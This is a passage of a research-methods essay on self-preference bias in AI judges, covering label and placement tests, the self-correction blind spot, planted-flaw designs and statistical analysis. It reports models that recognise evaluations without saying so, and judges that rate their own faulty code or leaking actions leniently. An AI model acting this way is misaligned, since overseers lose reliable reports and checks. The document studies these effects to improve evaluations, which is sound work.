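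Checking the judge's reasoning for such remarks will miss some cases. When Anthropic translated the internal activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 into words, it found conversations in which the model represented the situation as an evaluation, never mentioned this, and behaved well. A judge could likewise discount a label without saying so. Opus 4.8 showed no bias even in the variants where it had to score without reasoning first, which is some evidence against a deliberate correction worked out in its reasoning, but not against one made within the activations.

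Experimenters can make the test harder for the judge to spot. Both Chae and colleagues and Anthropic show one label per conversation, so that the judge never sees the same text under two names. Placing the author's name among routine details, as in a filename or a commit record, should attract less attention than an opening sentence about it. Experimenters can also vary some of those details so that authorship doesn't stand out. After the verdict, they can ask the judge who wrote the text and what the task was for; asking earlier would give the test away. The answers show whether the judge noticed the label, believed it and suspected a test.

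Dropping the runs in which the judge voices suspicion could leave runs that aren't comparable, because a judge may grow suspicious more readily under one label than the other. A cleaner approach is to manipulate the suspicion. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations linked to awareness of being evaluated. A researcher with access to a judge's activations could do the same during a label test. If the judge's preference for its own name then grew, and inhibiting random representations had no such effect, the judge had probably been adjusting its judgments because it suspected a test.

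## Reviewing work in the conversation that produced it

The layout of a conversation can imply who wrote a text, even without a label. To test the effect of layout, an experimenter has one model rate the same text twice. In one run, the user supplies the text in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the other, the text appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. As in a label test, the model and the text stay the same, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the conversation around the text.

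Some developer interfaces let an experimenter fill the judge's own turn with any words, a technique called prefilling. The text in that turn may therefore be something the judge just wrote there, something it wrote in an earlier run, or the work of another model or a person. A coding agent that reviews its own change is judging text it wrote, but developers who test reviewers on stored examples often insert text from elsewhere.

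Models respond both to who wrote a text and to where it appears. G. and Lindsey also varied placement when they measured how certain models were of the next word. Llama-3.1-70B was more certain when an answer was in its own turn than when it was in the user's turn or in plain text, and this effect was in addition to its greater certainty about answers it had written. However, models only sometimes detect an inserted turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted its earlier words. It detected 9% to 35% of insertions that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. A judge may therefore show no leniency towards inserted text simply because it did not identify the text as its own.

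### Ten models rating code and actions

Khullar and colleagues compared how models rated text when it came from the user in a new conversation, when it came from the model's previous turn, and when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. They tested ten models on four main datasets. Two covered code patches, which the models rated for correctness in one dataset and for risk in the other. The other two covered the actions of an assistant that could use tools such as email. In three datasets the models rated their own work, while the fourth consisted of 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios.

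The experiment on correct code is the most informative, because software tests determined which patches worked. The researchers evaluated the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

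The AUROC fell because ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones. An equal rise for all patches would leave their order unchanged, and a stricter pass mark could compensate for it. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, a developer can't tell a faulty patch from a working one from their ratings if both are rated 10.

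Khullar and colleagues argue that the full effect appears only when the judge wrote the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both placements that presented the patches as its own. But this comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, and Sonnet may just be less sensitive to placement. Tests that paired many judges with many authors provide better evidence. In those tests, the increases were mostly largest when judge and author were the same model.

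Even there, placement might matter most when a judge is uncertain, and a model may be least certain about its own mistakes. This is unlikely for GPT-5, which ranked its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation. A firmer test would insert patches from other models that the judge, in a fresh conversation, had rated the same as its own.

Inserted text can even make models' ratings harsher. When the researchers inserted essays about ethical dilemmas, only three of the ten models rated them as less harmful on average than in the baseline. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. A developer who relied on such a test might conclude that most of these models judge their own work harshly. But the ready-made computer-use scenarios did produce leniency, so a model doesn't always need to have produced the work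 itself to be lenient towards it.

Some individual ratings changed drastically. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases in which a model denied taking the action or substituted a safer one. Leaving these cases out may overstate the effect, because a model is probably less lenient toward an action it doesn't treat as its own.

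Telling a model in the baseline prompt who wrote a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, the bias didn't change consistently.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into the user's message or the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted text is "The answer is 3." Models usually objected when the user had written this, but when it was in their own reply they often stopped there. Tsui measures the difference as

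blind spot = 1 − (share put right in the model's own reply ÷ share put right in the user's message)

A model that puts right 80% of the user's errors and 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 open-weight models, none of them using extended reasoning, was 64.5%. These are the average shares of cases in which they reached the right answer:

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Same, with "Wait" added |
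|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%. Tsui separately tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

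These results are weaker evidence of lenient judging than they may appear, because nobody asked the model to check its own reply. A user's wrong answer invites a correction, but when the model itself has written "The answer is 3", its reply is already complete. The last column supports this reading, since most models found the error after the single word "Wait". The blind spot therefore mainly measures whether a model starts checking at all. This may also explain why it nearly vanished in models trained to reason at length, which often recheck their work unprompted. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference for Khullar and colleagues, but their judges had already been told to evaluate.

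The models in the main experiment hadn't made the errors themselves. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, and moved them to the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Some of that small gain might have come just from trying a second time.

Tsui changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed errors in its own reply, shifting them towards their state when the user had made the error, to show that the model's internal representation of who is speaking matters. On the school maths problems, right answers rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. But an error in the model's own reply is always in the latest, unfinished turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the text's position. Tsui therefore makes claims about conversational role,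 not authorship.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites Tsui's figures as the starting point for a theory of why writing a word makes an error in it harder to notice, but does not replicate them. The experiment by Khullar and colleagues supports the general idea, but it used a different task and measure.

### Accepting corrections to a draft

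Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for the same bias in revision and didn't find it. Four older, mid-tier models wrote answers to prompts from IFEval, the instruction-following test that Pombal and colleagues also used. The researchers used the official checking program to find 85 drafts that broke an instruction and to confirm, for each one, an edit that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Both models made the decision three times per draft.

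Authors rejected the good fixes 15.3% of the time and fresh judges 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive gap would mean that authors resist corrections to their own work. At face value, the interval rules out authors rejecting good fixes over 2.7 points more often than fresh judges, or over 12.9 points less often. The paper's warning that effects below about 13 points remain possible is therefore too cautious about resistance. It applies only to authors accepting good fixes more often than fresh judges do.

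However, the interval describes the difference between authors and these particular fresh judges, which isn't the same as the effect of authorship. The results by author show the problem:

| Author | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
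| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

The authors' rates are nearly equal, but the fresh judges' rates range from 8.8% to 43.6%. Without Llama's 13 drafts, the pooled gap shrinks from −5.1 to −0.9. Suppose Llama would reject only 5% of these fixes if it saw the drafts in a new conversation. Its 15.4% rejection rate would then include about 10 points of resistance to correcting its own work, yet the table would still show −28.2 because its drafts went to strict judges.

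Guey and Bougault used each model family as both author and fresh judge. Differences in strictness between families would largely cancel in the pooled figure if each had filled both roles equally often, but GPT-4o-mini wrote 34 of the drafts and Llama wrote 13. The researchers suggest having every other family judge each draft. This would average out unusually strict judges, but the author's own strictness would still affect the comparison. Having the author judge its draft in a new conversation would be cleaner.

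A rejected fix was also not always a sign of bias. One author rejected an edit that added a required name to a limerick because it spoiled the rhyme, which the checker doesn't test. The result is reasonable evidence that these models didn't stubbornly defend their drafts, but it can't rule out moderate resistance. The edits were also small and specific, and a model might readily accept such edits while overrating its draft as a whole.

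### Opening a new session

People often advise starting a new chat before asking a model to review its work. Song (2026) tested this advice in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that the model had written, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors found.

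| Session | What the reviewer sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |
| New session | The original request and the text | 23.8% |
| New session | The text only | 28.6% |

Reviews in a new session with the text alone scored 1.5 points higher than single reviews in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The paper's first version reported a clear advantage, but that result came from the first of three runs, and Song later excluded a same-session run whose records might not be genuine model output. Reviews in a new session did score clearly higher than second reviews in the same session, though the two sets of reviews also differed in language.

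Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that the text-only review changes two things at once by hiding both the original request and the conversation. Among reviewers that saw the request, the one in the same session scored slightly higher than the one in a new session. The experiment is also a weak test of a model's leniency towards its own mistakes, because the errors were planted and nothing the model had said earlier committed it to them.

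Using a different model may help more than starting a new session. One fresh review by Claude plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence.

Natural mistakes could give a more direct test. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old Python programs and then reviewed their own updates, catching about 68% of the unintended changes in behaviour. One model missed all of its own unintended changes, while the model that introduced the most caught every one. Several models correctly stated how division differs between the old and new versions of Python, then approved code that ignored the difference. These miss rates can't show leniency unless the same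 reviewer also judges the same updates placed elsewhere, such as in a new conversation, or comparable mistakes by others.

### Why placement might matter

One possible cause is a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let it answer again, often after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Visibility made little difference when they told Gemma that another model had given the first answer. The rates were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

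That suggests controlling for consistency by leaving the text in the earlier turn but attributing it to another model. Labels may work better here than in the code experiment because they contradict a cue already in the conversation, whereas Khullar and colleagues labeled text that the user had supplied. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, the model changed the answer 74.5% of the time.

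However, the judge's general tendency to agree with whatever is in its own turn can't fully explain the code results, because other models' patches in that turn mostly got little or no extra credit. The judge seems to respond to something in text it wrote itself.

Reasoning carried over from the writing stage could also make a judge lenient. If a model decides early that a bug is in one file, its notes may lead it to check only that file when it reviews the patch. An experimenter can remove this influence by deleting everything but the finished text before asking for the rating. Khullar and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning and still found a bias, so hidden reasoning isn't necessary for it, though comments and explanations within a patch can contain some of the same assumptions. Another test would copy the whole history into a user's message in a new conversation. If the leniency came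 from the reasoning, it should remain there.

Deference to the user would shrink the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because a deferential judge should go easier on a patch the user supplies. But it could hide resistance in the revision experiment, where the user proposes the edit and a deferential author may accept one it would otherwise reject. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, report that models readily give way when a user disputes their answer in a later turn, yet judge well when they see the conflicting arguments together. To control for deference, the experimenter can present both the text and any proposed edit as coming from a third party, and give no hint of the verdict the user wants. Adding useless edits that the judge ought to reject would show how much of its acceptance comes from deference.

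The format of the request may also matter. "Here is a proposed patch" and "Now rate the above patch" differ in wording and in how far the text is from the question. Khullar and colleagues tried several wordings of the baseline prompt and found only minor effects. A more general control is to test another model's text in both placements and subtract the change in its rating from the change for the judge's own text, which cancels any format effect that applies equally to both. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter could end the model's turn after the error and have the user ask "Is that right?" in both conditions, so that the model has to check the answer each time.

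## A test that separates the explanations

Each experiment so far varies one or two things, so its results fit several explanations. In a larger experiment, the experimenter can vary the author, label and placement of a text independently, and can also plant flaws and check whether the judge's review mentions them. The design below uses six models, two from each of three families. Each model writes texts and judges texts by all six, so it rates its own, those of the other model in its family and those of the four models from other families.

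The texts are 200-word summaries of short sets of notes, such as the results of a drug trial. Each model summarises the same 800 sets, and human writers summarise 200 of them at the same length. The judge always has the notes, so it can check every statement in a summary.

### Author, label and placement

Each judge scores summaries written by itself, its sibling, an unrelated model or a person. Each summary has no label, the label "you wrote this" or the label "someone else wrote this". ("Another model wrote this" would be false for the human summaries, and the word "model" might itself lower scores.) The summary appears either in the judge's earlier turn or in a message from the user. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations.

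| Placement and label | Judge's own summary | Anyone else's summary |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, no label | Blind judging | Blind judging |
| User's message, "you wrote this" | True label | False label |
| User's message, "someone else wrote this" | False label | True label |
| Own turn, no label | Layout correctly implies authorship | Inserted text, layout misleads |
| Own turn, "you wrote this" | True label | Inserted text, false label |
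| Own turn, "someone else wrote this" | False label, contradicts the layout | Inserted text, true label, contradicts the layout |

The experimenter has to insert someone else's summary, or the judge's own summary with a planted flaw, into the conversation as if the judge had written it there. Inserting the judge's own sound summary changes little. If a model has no hidden reasoning, a summary it has just written is indistinguishable from the same words put back after the same request. A reasoning model loses the reasoning that led to the text, which Khullar and colleagues thought might make the bias they measured smaller than in real use.

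Developer interfaces limit what an experimenter can insert into a conversation. Tsui used mostly open-weight models because few closed models let an experimenter begin a reply for the model to continue. Khullar and colleagues couldn't do this with reasoning models either, but they could insert a complete earlier turn and then ask for a rating in a new message, which is all the design here requires.

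The final request, which asks for a review, should be identical in both placements apart from the label. In one version, the user supplies the notes and asks for a summary, and the summary appears in the model's turn. In the other, the user supplies both the notes and the summary, and the model's turn contains only "Noted." In the last row of the table, the user must also explain the contradiction, for example by saying that they replaced the model's reply with someone else's. Some judges will still not accept the label, so the experimenter should ask them afterwards who wrote the text.

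### What each explanation predicts

In the two blind columns below, "extra credit" means the judge treats a text more favourably than outside judges do. In the next two columns, it means the judge treats the same text more favourably when only its label or placement changes.

| Explanation | Own text, blind | Sibling's text, blind | "You" instead of "someone else" | Own turn instead of user's message | Flaws the judge misses |
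|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | None | None | None | None | As many as outside judges miss |
| Shared taste | Yes | Yes, if the sibling writes the same way | None | None | No extra ones, but the score stays high |
| Familiarity | Yes | Some | None | Perhaps a little | More in any text it finds predictable |
| Shared error | Only if the text has a mistake the judge would make | Same | None | None | Mistakes it would make, in anyone's text |
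| Label loyalty | None | None | Yes | None | More under "you wrote this", in anyone's text |
| Commitment to earlier text | None | None | None | Yes | More in its own turn, perhaps only if it wrote the text |

More than one explanation can apply to the same judge, and their effects then add up. A judge that favors both its own style and text labeled as its own would give inflated scores in three columns.

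Quality gets "none" throughout because outside judges see the same quality.

A taste shared by all models would also produce "none" in the blind columns, because the outside judges are models too. Detecting it would require people to judge some of the summaries as well. This may be the most common kind of taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines the data from *AI–AI bias*, in which models preferred machine-written descriptions to human ones, and reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

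Taste, familiarity and recognition are hard to tell apart here. If a judge gives its own outputs extra credit in the blind columns, the next step is the rewriting test described earlier, which varies content and wording separately.

The effect of commitment may also depend on the label. If the judge is lenient toward text in its own turn because it believes it wrote that text, telling it that someone else did should remove the leniency. If the leniency persists when the judge believes the label, it comes from the text's position in the judge's turn.

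### Planting the flaws

Planting a flaw by changing a few words can leave traces in the text. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in models' answers with a random word such as "scarf" while the models were still writing. In all 19 models, the words that followed became harder to predict than in unedited answers. A realistic flaw is much less jarring, but an edit may still make the judge's own text look like someone else's. The judge might then catch the flaw because of the odd wording, and the experiment would underestimate its leniency.

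A cleaner method is to change the notes before the author sees them. Suppose that in the real notes, a drug reduced pain in patients under 60. The author receives notes with "over 60" instead and writes a fluent summary containing the mistake. The judge then checks the summary against the real notes. Nobody edits the summary, so the flaw is in the author's own style, and the method works for human authors as well as models. The author writes the sound version in the same way, from the real notes.

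The drawback is that the two versions differ in more than the flaw. For part of the material, the experimenter can therefore introduce the flaw by editing the text directly, and make harmless edits to the sound texts, such as changing "under 60" to "younger than 60", so that an edit doesn't signal a flaw. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used both changes that should lower the score and changes that shouldn't affect it. With open-weight judges, the experimenter can also check that both kinds of edit raise perplexity equally.

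The severity of the flaws is easy to match when every author summarises the same notes, because the experimenter can put the same mistake in each summary. If the texts differ too much for that, the experimenter can at least keep the type and number of errors the same. *Beyond Scores* (2026) had GPT-4o add an exact number of errors of a given type to news summaries and list the original and replacement words. Even an identical mistake may be easier to spot in a short, clear sentence than in a long one, so the experimenter still needs to check how often outside judges detect each error.

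The flaws also need to be real. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and left the contradicting evidence in place so that a reviewer could find each one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) filtered out edits that weren't errors or that readers would take for typos, then checked a sample of 40 by hand.

The difficulty of the flaws also matters. The two models in Alharbi's study found only 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and none of those that reversed a trend. If a judge misses nearly every flaw in other models' texts, it has little room to miss more in its own. A pilot should therefore select flaws that judges catch perhaps 60% to 90% of the time in unrelated models' texts.

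Testing the shared-error explanation requires mistakes that the judge made itself, so the flaws planted so far can't test it. Instead, the experimenter collects mistakes that each judge made unprompted and plants them in the other authors' summaries. A judge that overlooks its own misreading of a trial in everyone's summary doesn't recognize the error, while one that overlooks it only in its own summary is being lenient.

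### Asking for flaws as well as a score

The judge should list any factual errors, quoting and explaining each one, then say whether the summary contains an error, and finally give a score from 0 to 10. A score alone can't show whether the judge missed a flaw or found it but penalized it lightly. Suppose a judge gives a flawed summary 5 when told "someone else wrote this" and 8 when told "you wrote this". If it lists the error only in the first case, the label affected whether it detected the error. If it lists the error both times, the label affected only how many points it deducted.

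To measure forgiveness, the experimenter should compare scores only on texts where the judge named the flaw under both labels. Otherwise the scores being compared may cover different sets of flaws, since a lenient judge might name only the glaring ones in its own work.

Someone then has to mark the lists. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both its location and its nature. A language model did the marking, and it agreed with a human on 92.1% of 63 checked judgments. In the experiment proposed here, the marker shouldn't know which model was the judge, who wrote the summary or how it was labelled. A judge that treats the summary as its own may write "my summary", so the experimenter should remove such phrases before marking begins.

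The wording of the yes-or-no question can affect the answer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. Four of the models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased toward the word "No". Half of the requests here should therefore use the question "Does the summary contain an error?" and the other half "Is the summary free of errors?"

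### Separating leniency from poor detection

A judge that flags fewer flaws in its own text may be lenient, or it may just be worse at finding them there. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two. It needs two rates:

- *H*, the share of flawed texts that the judge flags
- *F*, the share of sound texts that it flags

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.8) = 0.84 and *z*(0.2) = −0.84. Then

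*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Detection is measured by *d′*, which is zero for a judge that flags sound and flawed texts equally often. The threshold for flagging is *c*. It is positive for a judge that is reluctant to flag anything and negative for one that flags readily. Here are three possible results for the same judge:

| Texts | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
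| Other authors' | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Its own, if it is lenient | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Its own, if it detects flaws less well | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

In both of the last two rows, the judge misses 35% of the flaws in its own texts instead of 20%. The lenient judge also raises fewer false alarms, so its ability to tell flawed texts from sound ones is unchanged and only its threshold has moved. The judge in the last row raises more false alarms, so it is worse at telling the two apart when the texts are its own, but it doesn't favour them. An experiment that used only flawed texts couldn't distinguish these cases.

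In real results, the judge may have both a higher threshold and poorer detection. This happens, for example, if *H* falls to 0.65 while *F* stays at 0.20, which gives a *d′* of 1.23 and a *c* of 0.23. The code experiment by Khullar and colleagues, in which ratings rose most for faulty patches, probably shows both effects.

Sound texts also matter because many judges reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections. A judge that flags nearly everything will catch almost every flaw, but that is weak evidence of its ability.

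*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a threshold can move by itself. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied the length and detail of an accompanying account of how the assistant had checked each recommendation. With no account, the models rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With the most elaborate account, they rejected all of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although detection was no worse. The models had become more inclined to reject recommendations, and their threshold, *c*, fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

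Those near-perfect rates are a problem because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual fix, which *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) also uses, is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating the rates. A judge that flags 20 of 20 flawed texts then gets *H* = 20.5/21 and *z*(*H*) = 1.98, while one that flags 200 of 200 gets 2.81. The *d′* for a perfect record therefore depends on the number of texts, which is another reason to choose flaws of moderate difficulty.

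A higher *c* also doesn't prove leniency when the texts differ. If a judge's own summaries are clearer and better organised, any reader may be less suspicious of both the sound and the flawed ones. That lowers both *H* and *F*, as a higher threshold would. Dong and colleagues also note that *c* depends on the mix of examples and can't be compared across tests with different mixes. Outside judges can again provide a correction. If the judge's *c* is 0.45 higher on its own texts than on others', and outside judges' *c* is 0.15 higher on those same texts, the remaining 0.30 is favouritism. Comparisons of labels or placements don't need this correction, because the text stays the same.

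Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, should also stay the same. Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* and found that raising the temperature changed both detection and threshold.

### The regression

One regression can estimate all these effects together. Let *x* be +½ for a flawed text and −½ for a sound one. The model is

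*z*(probability of a flag) = readiness + detection × *x*

For a flawed text this gives *z*(*H*), and for a sound one *z*(*F*), so detection is *d′* and readiness is −*c*. Readiness is itself a sum:

readiness = judge + author + item + λ₁ own + λ₂ family + λ₃ "you" + λ₄ "someone else" + λ₅ own turn + λ₆ (own × own turn)

Detection has the same terms with separate coefficients, κ₁ to κ₆.

The first three terms come from the additive model used earlier for scores. The judge term measures severity, the author term measures how suspicious an author's texts look to every judge, and the item term measures the difficulty of each set of notes. The remaining terms are indicators that equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. "Family" equals 1 for texts by the judge or its sibling, and "own" equals 1 only for the judge's texts, so λ₁ compares the judge's texts with its sibling's. Label loyalty is λ₃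 − λ₄. Commitment is λ₅ if it applies to any text in the judge's turn, and λ₆ if the judge must also have written the text.

A negative λ means leniency, and a negative κ means poorer detection. With "own" as the only switch and no item term, the lenient judge in the table above would have λ = −0.45 and κ = −0.02, and the judge with poorer detection would have λ = 0 and κ = −0.91.

Detection also needs judge and author terms. Without them, differences in judges' sensitivity could look like self-preference, as in the simple additive model. Running the regression with the 0-to-10 score in place of *z* shows whether taste raises scores without affecting the flags.

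### How many texts

Suppose a judge flags 80% of the flaws in other authors' texts, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 75% in its own. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), applied to two separate sets of texts, gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

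So each group needs about 1,090 flawed texts. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5 would take about four times as many. Many of the experiments described so far used far fewer.

Pairing reduces the number. In a label comparison, the judge sees the same text twice in separate conversations, and it has no memory of the first when it reads the second. Only texts on which the verdict changes then matter. Suppose the judge drops its flag on 7.5% of texts when the label changes to "you wrote this", and adds one on 2.5%. The net fall is still 5 points, but detecting it takes only

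*n* = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 306 texts

Comparing two authors' summaries of the same notes reduces the required sample size less, because the texts differ. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, it falls from 1,090 to about 765, so the design uses 800 sets of notes.

Repeating each judgment also helps. In an example by Miller, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the remaining variation.

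Repeats and related texts are not independent evidence. If a set of notes is confusing, every summary of it may confuse the judge, so the standard errors should treat each set of notes as one cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large. Suppose an experimenter plants five different flaws per set of notes, and the resulting changes in verdict have a correlation of 0.2 within a set. The number of texts then has to rise by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, from 306 to about 550. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons.

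The full experiment is large but feasible. Each judge reviews summaries written by itself, its sibling and one unrelated model, in both versions and under all six combinations of label and placement, for a total of 28,800 reviews. Blind reviews of the other three models' summaries add 4,800, and the human summaries add 2,400. The six judges together write 216,000 reviews. The human summaries are the most expensive part, and because there are only 200 of them, the comparison with people will be the least precise.

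### Showing that there is no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a judge is fair, because the experiment may have been too small. Song makes this point about cross-model review, where a model from another company did about as well as a fresh session of the original model. To conclude that any effect is negligible, the experimenter has to state beforehand how large an effect would matter.

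Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in flagging and declares the judge fair if the whole interval is between −5 and +5. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.) An interval from −2 to +3 passes, but one from −4 to +9 is inconclusive, even though it includes zero. If the judge really flags 80% of flaws in both groups, the experimenter needs about 1,100 unpaired texts per group for an 80% chance of passing. With pairing, and verdicts that change on 10% of texts, about 340 are enough.

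The margin should depend on how the judge will be used. A judge for a leaderboard whose top models are one point apart needs a much narrower margin than one that only has to catch gross errors. The margin can also apply to the threshold *c*, where a shift of 0.17 takes *H* from 80% to 75% and *F* from 20% to about 16%.

With a 5-point margin, the revision experiment by Guey and Bougault would rule out that authors reject meaningfully more often than the particular fresh judges it used. It wouldn't show that the two groups behave alike, because its interval includes authors rejecting well over 5 points less often.

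Two further checks test whether the whole procedure works. The first is to run the same judge twice under identical conditions, where any difference must be noise. The second is to introduce a known effect, for instance by telling the judge to overlook small errors in half of the conversations, and confirm that the analysis detects it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier instrument by Kaplan that used both checks, along with equivalence margins fixed in advance.

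### Several judges, and judges that can't judge

If six unbiased judges are tested independently, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look biased. Chae et al. and Ansari et al. both controlled this risk with the Holm correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its limit. If the *p*-values are 0.003, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three limits are 0.0083, 0.01 and 0.0125, so only two judges count as biased, compared with four without the correction.

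The correction reduces statistical power, so at the strictest limit the experiment needs about one and a half times as many texts to compensate. The 800 sets of notes are still ample for comparing labels and placements, but comparisons between authors will miss some differences of 5 points in single judges.

Some judges may be unable to do the task. In the story experiment, for example, the two judges that Chae and colleagues excluded gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. Excluding judges can determine the result, as it did there, so the experimenter should fix the exclusion rule beforehand. One possible rule excludes a judge if its *d′* is below 0.5, or if more than 80% of its scores fall on two neighbouring points. The experimenter should apply the rule only to pilot texts by unrelated models, so that a judge's scores for its own work can't affect whether it is excluded.

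The rule should also state which analyses it covers. A judge that can't find flaws can't be used to test whether it overlooks flaws in its own outputs, but it can still respond to a label, as both of those judges did.
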